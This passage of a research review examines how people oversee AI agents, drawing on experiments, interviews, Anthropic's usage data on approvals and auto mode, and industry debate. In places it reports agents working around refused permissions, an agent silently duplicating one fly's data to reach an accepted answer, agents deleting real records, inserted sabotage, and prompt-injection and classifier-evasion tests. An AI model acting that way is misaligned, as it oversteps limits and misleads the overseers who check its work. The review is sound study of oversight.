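| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original rules and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
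| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version stated the combined effect of the agent's actions, for instance that the attachment contained raw invoice data, and linked it to the relevant log entries. It didn't show reviewers whether the action broke a rule. After statistical adjustment, its advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

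Most of the improvement came from giving people facts that the short prompt left out. Without the user's rules or the agent's earlier actions, reviewers had little chance of recognising many of the unsafe requests. Both displays in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study included the full trace, so the study mainly compared ways of organising and highlighting that information. Hossain and colleagues' comparison of their last two versions did the same. In both cases, it is uncertain whether this made reviewers more accurate.

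Showing supervisors more therefore seems to improve supervision when a decision depends on a fact they couldn't otherwise see. When they already have the full trace, arranging it better may save them time, but these experiments don't establish that they will catch more mistakes.

The extra information also takes longer to read. At the median times, a reviewer could answer about 220 short prompts an hour, but only 93 with a full log. Participants answered 12 requests in a session of about 20 minutes, and half of those requests were unsafe, so we can learn little about approval fatigue from the results. Hossain and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off when people oversaw agents that operate a computer through its screen. Oversight helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

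Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that tracks where each file's contents come from, without human reviewers. When it could block actions by itself, the share of attacks that led to a prohibited effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent. The tests differed too much to compare the software directly with the human reviewers, but the result suggests that containment can work well when a user has stated a rule clearly enough for software to apply it.

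### Rules set in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one form of graduated control against simpler schemes. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

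One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. Before the day began, participants in a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

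| Scheme | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Participants' own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower (interval 8.1 to 32.1) than that of people asked to approve each action. It was also 14.5 points lower than the rate under automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

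Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules rarely settled whether an action could go ahead. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan can't explain the difference. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

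Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that approved every action, 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call that many people might welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. But in the group with rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that they were prompted about and had said beforehand the agent should never take.

The experiment used a simulation with no real money or personal data. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the original random assignment. An analysis without them gave a similar result, but that group then had only 16 people.

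Yan's results are evidence against broad rules that untrained users write in a few seconds, but not necessarily against graduated control in general. An organisation could sort actions into tiers beforehand and forbid some outright. In Yan's simulation, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

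More specific rules, such as "allow messages to this recipient", might work better. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) takes this approach with ConLeash, which reuses an approval only within limits on the tool and its inputs. Its comparison with a baseline had 16 participants, so it could detect only large differences in how often people stop harmful actions.

None of these experiments tested the controls that would have mattered most during the database migration, such as pausing one subagent while the others continue, or undoing a single batch of deletions. Users seem to want controls like these. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, four participants wanted to return to a faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. Four also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal.

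## Interviews and fieldwork with people who supervise agents

People who use agents at work decide for themselves how much to check, usually with a deadline in mind, whereas participants in an experiment check because a researcher has asked them to. To learn what people do at work, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They published the results in June 2026 as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*.

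Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, on separate teams, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted heavy users at well-resourced companies, and they expect less experienced people to have more severe versions of the same difficulties.

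The interviewed developers supervised agents in four ways: they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it during the run and reviewed its work afterwards. This division partly reflects the interview questions, which covered what developers did before, during and after a run. However, the developers distinguished planning from monitoring without being asked to.

### Before the run

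Some developers set limits carefully by maintaining a file of standing instructions for the agent, listing things it must never delete or barring it from using certain code libraries. Others kept the default controls. One had seen videos about changing the settings but hadn't explored them much. Another hadn't set up his agent because a different team had integrated it and had probably chosen the model too. Several participants felt they had little control over how an agent worked, whatever they did. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to participants' reliance on prompts for each task instead of standing instructions.

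Developers can therefore leave defaults unchanged for different reasons, and a record of their settings would not show which reason applied. The developer who had watched the videos had controls and didn't use them, which suggests that adding more would not have helped him. The developer whose agent came from another team may have lacked the authority to change it.

Planning took more effort. Developers drafted plans with the agent, divided large tasks into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important part of the code themselves. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a large project, because it would make a technical decision in one part and a conflicting one hours later. Small tasks also made review easier, since each changed fewer files.

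The hard part was knowing how much to specify, because developers often couldn't tell in advance which details an agent would fail to infer. One participant described a program for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent given only this description writes code for exactly that break, but the participant wanted a setting for how long to stop.

The computational biology team that Passi and Singh studied had the same problem. The team compared "minimal" prompts, which gave the agent a goal, the data and the desired output, with "maximal" prompts, which added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. The lead researcher had expected the minimal prompt to cost more, because the agent would have to explore, but the maximal prompt used more tokens (the units of text that determine a run's price).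 The team also worried that a maximal prompt would give away the solution. For an ordinary user, the drawback is the labour, because a supervisor who writes out every step of a database migration, and defines exactly what counts as a duplicate, has already done much of the work she wanted to delegate.

### Why developers rarely watched, and why redirection failed

Participants rarely monitored agents during a run, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too small to need it. Runs on production software typically lasted between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so developers could glance at them or wait for the result. Some prototypes took 20 to 25 minutes, but those were exceptions.

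This is weak evidence against the value of live displays, because the developers had arranged their work so they wouldn't need them. When a task lasts several hours, much can go wrong before the person who delegated it sees the result.

When developers did notice trouble, it was often because a run or conversation had gone on unusually long. Two participants called correcting the agent at that point inefficient or unreliable, and one said that giving the agent the right context didn't get it back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

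The interviews don't establish why this happens. One possible reason is that the agent's earlier mistakes stay in its context window and keep influencing the model after the correction. Another participant noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents did things he hadn't asked for, and he blamed the accumulated context. Starting again removes that context, and little is lost when a run takes a minute and the developer can discard the code. In the database migration, however, starting again would not restore the 1,900 deleted records.

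These accounts complicate the case for graduated control. A pause button is useful only if the agent does better after the pause. If corrections often fail, supervisors may benefit more from being able to return the agent to a point before the mistake, as the debugging tool AGDebugger allows.

A later study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found more intervention. It drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners in five countries between June and August 2026, followed by a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions and oversight, 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 40 per cent said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers. Agents may have been doing longer tasks by 2026, but the questions also differed. Someone who rarely monitors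 an agent and interrupts it once a month could truthfully choose the first answer.

One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was respecting the limits the refusals were meant to set. Salerno and colleagues conclude that users need separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach. In the migration, a supervisor who refused a delete command might find that the agent had moved the same records to an archive instead.

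### Four shortcuts in review

Developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work after a run. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Each correction also required another full review, since the agent might have changed something else. Developers used four shortcuts to cope.

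Developers who had worked on a plan with an agent often assumed that the agent had followed it, and checked the plan instead of the work. One said he didn't care what the agent did in between. Checking the plan fails when the agent departs from it or when the plan leaves out the important detail. For example, rereading the migration plan would not have revealed any deletions.

**Trusting passed tests.** Test results are much quicker to read than code. One developer thought people could stop reading an agent's code if the tests captured everything they wanted, though he insisted that people must take full responsibility for the tests. But a test covers only what somebody thought of. If the agent also writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests. A test that no two records share a name and address would pass after the migration because the agent had deleted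 300 real customers. People can also misinterpret the results of their own checks, as some participants did in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Developers skimmed outputs, summaries and the agent's stated reasons, and sometimes asked the agent to draw a diagram of its changes. One accepted the work if it seemed to match the stated reasons. Another estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10 per cent of the time, and just as confident when they were wrong. A diagram drawn by the agent can also repeat the agent's mistakes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 94 per cent of more than 100 developers missed sabotage that an agent had inserted, most commonly because they had done little review of the code.

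**Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory.** One developer released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted he wasn't qualified to judge Go code. People who rely on an agent this way trust it most where they are least able to notice its mistakes. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Two agents told to "make sure the data is clean" could easily both decide to delete duplicates, whether or not the user wanted that.

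While analysing the interviews, one researcher saw these shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways of coping. They settled on calling them imperfect but necessary. The interviews don't measure how risky the shortcuts are, because nobody counted the errors that got through. Skimming may be sensible for a prototype that a developer will throw away next week.

### When the result looks right

Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows in more detail how a mistake can survive a check of the output. The laboratory asked an agent to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare their speed with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it duplicated one fly's data to stand for all the others. That fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and initially passed. The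 team discovered the substitution only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

For example, suppose five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 5. An agent that copied the third fly's data five times would also get an average of 5, but if it copied the last fly's data, it would get 9. Copying also removes the differences between the flies, so the effect would seem far more consistent than it was.

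A correct final number is therefore poor evidence of a correct method. But the team could have made the output check harder to pass, for instance by asking for each fly's average or repeating the task on other data. The case is stronger evidence against relying on one final number than against checking outputs in general.

In the other case, the output itself would be wrong. The task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or moving through the air in each frame of a video. The lead researcher began by checking that the traces of the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks. The next steps were to calculate the leg's speed, smooth out the noise and label the leg as moving whenever its speed exceeded a threshold. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, and a separate file records whether it is walking in each frame.

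The researcher explained that errors sometimes arise when data pass between these files or between programming languages. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so if an agent does not adjust for this, every label can shift by one frame. The program still runs without an error message, the legs still alternate and the plot still looks plausible.

If a leg landed or lifted every ten frames, a one-frame shift would make one label in ten wrong, always at the moment of landing or lifting. Someone studying the timing of steps would have bad data, but the shift is so small that looking harder at the plot probably wouldn't help. A short artificial recording with a known landing frame would expose the error immediately, but to think of that test, a reviewer has to know that the two languages count differently. A more detailed display wouldn't provide that knowledge of a likely failure.

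Passi and Singh use this example to explain which cues would help someone monitor a run. But the team reviews only finished runs, so it is uncertain whether a person could use these cues in time to intervene. Because the team's job is to evaluate agents, it may also study traces more closely than a biologist who just wants the result.

### Keeping track of several agents

Evidence for a visibility gap is stronger among people who run several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people from their own research organisation at Microsoft, half of them doctoral interns. Participants typically ran three sessions at once. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. No orchestrator coordinated these sessions, so participants had to do it themselves.

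All 14 participants found it demanding to supervise several agents at once. They often missed an error or a request for clarification and later discovered that an agent had been stuck. After concentrating on one window, one participant couldn't remember, or even find, the instructions given in another. Ten arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, but those who split one screen among several sessions had windows so small that they easily missed details. Seven kept written logs of decisions and results. Eleven divided the work so that agents wouldn't interfere with one another, and one found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

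Long and colleagues then built a planning tool, automatic logs and a dashboard that showed which agents were working and which needed attention. In a test with 16 developers on short coding tasks, participants completed tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate with these tools and supervised, on average, one more agent at their busiest moment. Fourteen preferred the tools to their usual set-up. But neither their sense of control nor their reported success in redirecting agents improved significantly.

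Subagents are harder to follow than separate sessions because the user may never see their instructions. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said it was impossible to see what subagents were doing or what instructions they were using.

A similar account comes from RISE, a Swedish research institute. In a blog post, the AI researcher Laurynas Adomaitis describes a conversation with research director Sverker Janson, who can have seven agent terminals open at once. The terminals don't show how a decision in one affects the work in another. The two also discussed an experiment in which a group of agents worked on a software product for two weeks with little human involvement. The agents got stuck in loops when every intermediate result had to be perfect before the next step could begin. This suggests that adding checkpoints can stall a project, but the post gives too little detail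 to judge how strong the evidence is.

### Outside software and science

Field studies of people who supervise agents in other kinds of work are scarce. The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use across 26 fields, including finance and health care. One team they interviewed had built an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers.

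In the survey, 68 per cent of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams said they first deployed agents inside their own organisation, where mistakes had milder consequences and people were more available to supervise. Experts in the field often checked the final output. Like the developers who delegated one-minute tasks, these organisations made supervision easier by limiting how much an agent could do alone.

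But Pan and colleagues spoke to the people who built the agents. A builder can say that a clinician checks each insurance request, but may not know how carefully the clinician reads it at the end of a shift. Limiting an agent to ten steps before a person checks its work also doesn't show how many errors that person catches.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. They had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and marking. The workload was mostly tolerable, and the tutors had a fair amount of freedom in how they did the reviews. But the work was repetitive, and they couldn't see whether their feedback made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it, and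 updated the assistant with it only once.

The researchers added several features to the interface, including a filter for choosing conversations, which made the work more interesting, and a way to share conversations with other tutors, which created a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. Changes to the interface couldn't fix this, because for most of the semester their feedback had no effect on the assistant.

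This suggests that supervision may also weaken over time because people who report mistakes and never see a correction have less reason to look for the next one, even with good visibility and enough time. The study didn't measure whether the tutors became less accurate, though. The assistant only talked to students and couldn't act on their files or accounts, and all the tutors were computing students.

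### What small, expert samples can establish

Interviews with 17 people can show that a practice exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is. The absence of a practice from the interviews also means little. If one developer in ten supervised agents in a particular way, a random sample of 17 would include none of them about 17 per cent of the time. These samples weren't random either. Dhanorkar and colleagues found participants through professional contacts and referrals, and most worked for one company with generous computing budgets. Developers who pay for every run might stop a failing agent sooner than these participants did.

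Studies of experts can show that experience doesn't remove a problem. If people with ten years' experience struggle to review an agent's code, beginners probably do too. But beginners may supervise differently. They may not know how to divide a project into one-minute tasks, in which case they would need live monitoring more than the experts did.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand or supervise a system. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73 per cent claimed to fully understand what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Observation avoids some of this, but the screen recordings used in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten American developers, cannot show whether anyone was reading an open window.

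The studies also overlap, since Passi worked on both the interviews and the laboratory fieldwork, and two of the interview samples came mainly or entirely from Microsoft. Salerno and colleagues' results provide a more independent check. Their participants also set limits beforehand, stepped in during runs and reviewed work afterwards. Of the survey respondents, 42 per cent sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. But the answer options came from the earlier interviews, and the researchers recruited partly through online groups interested in AI agents, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

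When asked what they wanted, 58 per cent chose lasting information or audit logs and 56 per cent chose finer control over permissions or resources. This suggests that supervisors notice these gaps themselves, but it doesn't show that filling them would prevent mistakes. Someone too busy to read an agent's reasoning may also be too busy to read a better log, although they could still consult it if a customer complained.

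## Usage data on approvals and interruptions

A company that runs an agent product can count approvals, refusals and interruptions across millions of sessions, which researchers who interview a few dozen people cannot do. Anthropic has published some of its counts.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents. The researchers saw each API call in isolation and couldn't reliably tell which calls belonged to the same run. Privacy constraints kept them from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it, for example by judging how complex a task was.

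Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran on full auto-approve. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

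Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" as they gain experience. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

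The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns leave little to watch. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. If experienced users do watch their agents, their watching matters mostly in these rare long turns.

### Are experienced users watching?

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Its other data make this plausible. In Claude Code, people interrupted more often on complex tasks. On the public API, 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent for highly complex ones. Harder tasks could therefore produce more interruptions and fewer approvals of single actions, even if users did not become better at supervising.

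The mix of users may also explain part of the change. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, while people who stopped after 20 sessions affect only the figures for beginners. Default settings matter too, because Claude Code at the time asked for approval of each action until the user changed this.

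A survey of 203 developers lends some support to the idea that the mix of users matters. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation and differences between activities for only 2.1 per cent. But tasks within an activity can vary in difficulty, so harder tasks could still be an explanation.

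Measuring interruptions per turn is also a problem because longer turns offer more chances to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long as beginners' turns, and both groups interrupted equally often per minute, a rate of 5 per cent of turns for beginners would become 9 per cent for experienced users.

The two averages don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt more often. Experienced users could interrupt 5 per cent of turns in the 40 per cent of sessions on auto-approve, the same rate as beginners, and 11.7 per cent of turns in the other sessions. If all sessions had the same number of turns, their overall rate would still be 9 per cent. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session, ideally for the same users over time, would settle this.

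Even a real rise in interruptions might be weak evidence about safety. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Another 7 per cent came from people who had enough help to continue alone. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

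The survey also suggests that people who delegate more may not take greater care to compensate. Wu and colleagues compared the agent's autonomy in each of the 11 activities with how often developers approved each of seven kinds of action without close review. More autonomy went with less scrutiny in 48 of the 77 comparisons. Autonomy had no significant association with the use of safeguards. Still, 57 per cent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and someone who relies on watching might reasonably pay less attention to approval prompts. The data are self-reported, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because they were completed suspiciously fast.

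Experienced users auto-approve more sessions and interrupt more turns, so it is reasonable to hypothesize that users move from approving actions to watching the agent as they gain experience. The counts do not show that experienced users pay closer attention or prevent more harm.

### What an approval rate cannot reveal

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking most individual users to approve each action and use an automated check instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

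An approval rate alone can't show whether a supervisor catches harmful actions. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the supervisor refuses 30. Her approval rate is 97 per cent. She may have refused all 10 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, perhaps because she preferred another method. Or she may have refused 30 harmless actions and approved all 10 harmful ones. Refusing 30 actions at random would catch 0.3 harmful ones on average.

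The approval rate is more informative when harmful prompts outnumber refusals, because some harmful prompts must then have been approved. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts had been harmful, the 30 refusals would have left at least 20 of them approved. But harmful prompts are probably much rarer than that. In the February study, Claude judged only 0.8 per cent of API tool calls to be irreversible. Those calls came from other agents, and reversible actions can also do harm, but if harmful prompts in Claude Code are about as rare, a person who approves 97 per cent of prompts could still be refusing every harmful one.

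Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, or checking a sample of prompts afterwards would show how well people review.

Anthropic's other figures are somewhat better evidence of fatigue. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, though, and people may reject a plan only to adjust it. Users have also removed many of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking them, and 43 per cent have one that lets an interpreter such as Python run, which in practice allows any command.

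People may remove prompts because they are tired, trust the agent or have a deadline. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Prompts can also provide too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains, which even an alert supervisor can't see from the prompt.

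### How automated review works

In auto mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow each of the agent's tool calls. It is meant to block actions that are destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

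Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, but users and administrators could choose another mode. On 22 October it announced that the same default would extend to most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. It was to notify Enterprise customers before changing their default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

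Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It published these results:

| Test | Auto mode | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 paid testers | Blocked 89% | Testers blocked 13.6% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested | 2.4% | 6.3% under manual approval |
| Synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research | Missed 7% | Missed 12% before improvements |
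| Malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads, tested by Trajectory Labs | 0 of 720 attacks succeeded | 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off |

Only the first two rows compare auto mode with people, so the tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs can't show whether auto mode is better than manual review. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs compared models and settings, and found that 5.83 per cent of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under the automated review in Codex. The newest Claude models resisted almost every attack even without permission checks, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to improve.

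### The 1,053 testers

The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases.

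Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, so in this experiment at least, a tired human reviewer added very little protection.

The study also found direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, however, because testers missed about 83 per cent of these commands even early in a session.

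One possible explanation is that nothing the testers valued was at risk. Approving a deletion in somebody else's test environment may be sensible. It probably also matters how rare danger was. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, and people with an equally brief prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe ones. The testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. Real agent work is probably closer to the testers' situation, although developers working on their own code have more to lose.

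The study doesn't report what share of safe commands each reviewer blocks. A fair comparison needs this figure, because an auto mode classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work. But a blocking rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

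A block also doesn't always prevent the action. If Claude then asks the user for permission, the user may approve it.

### Flagged sessions

The second comparison with people uses real work from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity rating of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Unrequested harm rated 7 or higher appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4 per cent under auto mode.

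These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If monitoring flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions, 6.3 per cent would be about 6 sessions with serious harm. If it flagged 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, 2.4 per cent would be about 7. Auto mode would then have had slightly more sessions with serious harm despite its lower percentage. The comparison can't rule this out without the number of sessions flagged in each mode.

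People also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because their work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Others may have used auto mode for the longest and most ambitious tasks, which would have the opposite effect.

Anthropic is evaluating its own product, and it benefits if people let Claude work for longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). The two outside companies either worked with Anthropic or were commissioned by it. These conflicts of interest don't make the results wrong, and the gap in the tester study is too large to dismiss as chance, but the size of the advantage in ordinary work is still uncertain.

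### Independent tests

The automated reviewer in Yan's experiment was built on Claude Sonnet 5 but was separate from auto mode. It referred every unrequested action to participants, who approved nearly half of them. When automated review leaves the final decision to a person, the protection it offers is limited by how well that person decides.

Automated reviewers also have weaknesses. Yan cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A reviewer that reads only a command may also be unable to tell what the command will do. If a developer asks an agent to remove old build files, the agent might run the project's own cleaning script, which could delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

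In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six existing systems, including auto mode with a substitute classifier model, on tasks with hidden dangers of this kind. Harm occurred in 35.3 to 94.1 per cent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8 per cent for their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy and examines the effects before allowing it. They also cite an earlier figure from Anthropic that auto mode missed 17 per cent of real actions in which the agent had gone too far. None of these tests compares auto mode with people reviewing the same commands, so nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated its central result.

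### The case for replacing human approval

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued in an interview with The Register that human approval isn't necessarily the best safeguard for agents. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* summarises the interview. Brandwine bases his argument on the "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. For example, a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. He expects people who approve agents' actions to decline in the same way, doing a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one.

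Brandwine would replace approval of each action with limits and accountability. Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so a log shows that an agent acted on behalf of an employee. The employee who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the system narrows those permissions for each task.

Limits have problems too. According to Brandwine, an agent upgrading a database can keep trying to delete and recreate it. If the system only refuses permission, the agent looks for another way to delete it. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service works much better. In auto mode, Claude also looks for another route after a block, and its next attempt is safe only if it takes the reason for the block into account or the classifier blocks that attempt too.

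The positions of Google, Microsoft and IBM differ, although The Next Web presents them as agreeing with Amazon. Google describes agents that do routine security work while people oversee them. IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of development and warns that putting a human in the loop can become "liability laundering". That concern resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Brandwine's alternative doesn't remove it, because holding the person who deployed the agent responsible for all its actions is fair only if that person could set its limits. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* makes clear that Brandwine objects to frequent approvals at high speed, not to all human supervision.

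Industry analyst Jason Bloomberg had accepted much of this criticism a few weeks earlier but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), he lists automation bias, overload, reviewers with no power to fix anything and displays that hide what they need to know. But he expects tighter limits on agents to fail as well, because businesses will keep pushing for faster, more powerful automation. He proposes that agents assist people but never make decisions that directly affect the business. This would avoid much of the approval problem, but it would also give up most of what companies want from agents. Bloomberg offers no evidence that organisations could keep to this restriction under the commercial pressure he describes.

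Amazon's own practice is the most useful reply to Brandwine. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that in March 2026, after a series of outages, the company began to require a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level engineers. Guidance on the AWS security blog also suggests that automated checks may be enough for many low-risk changes, while higher-risk ones warrant human review.

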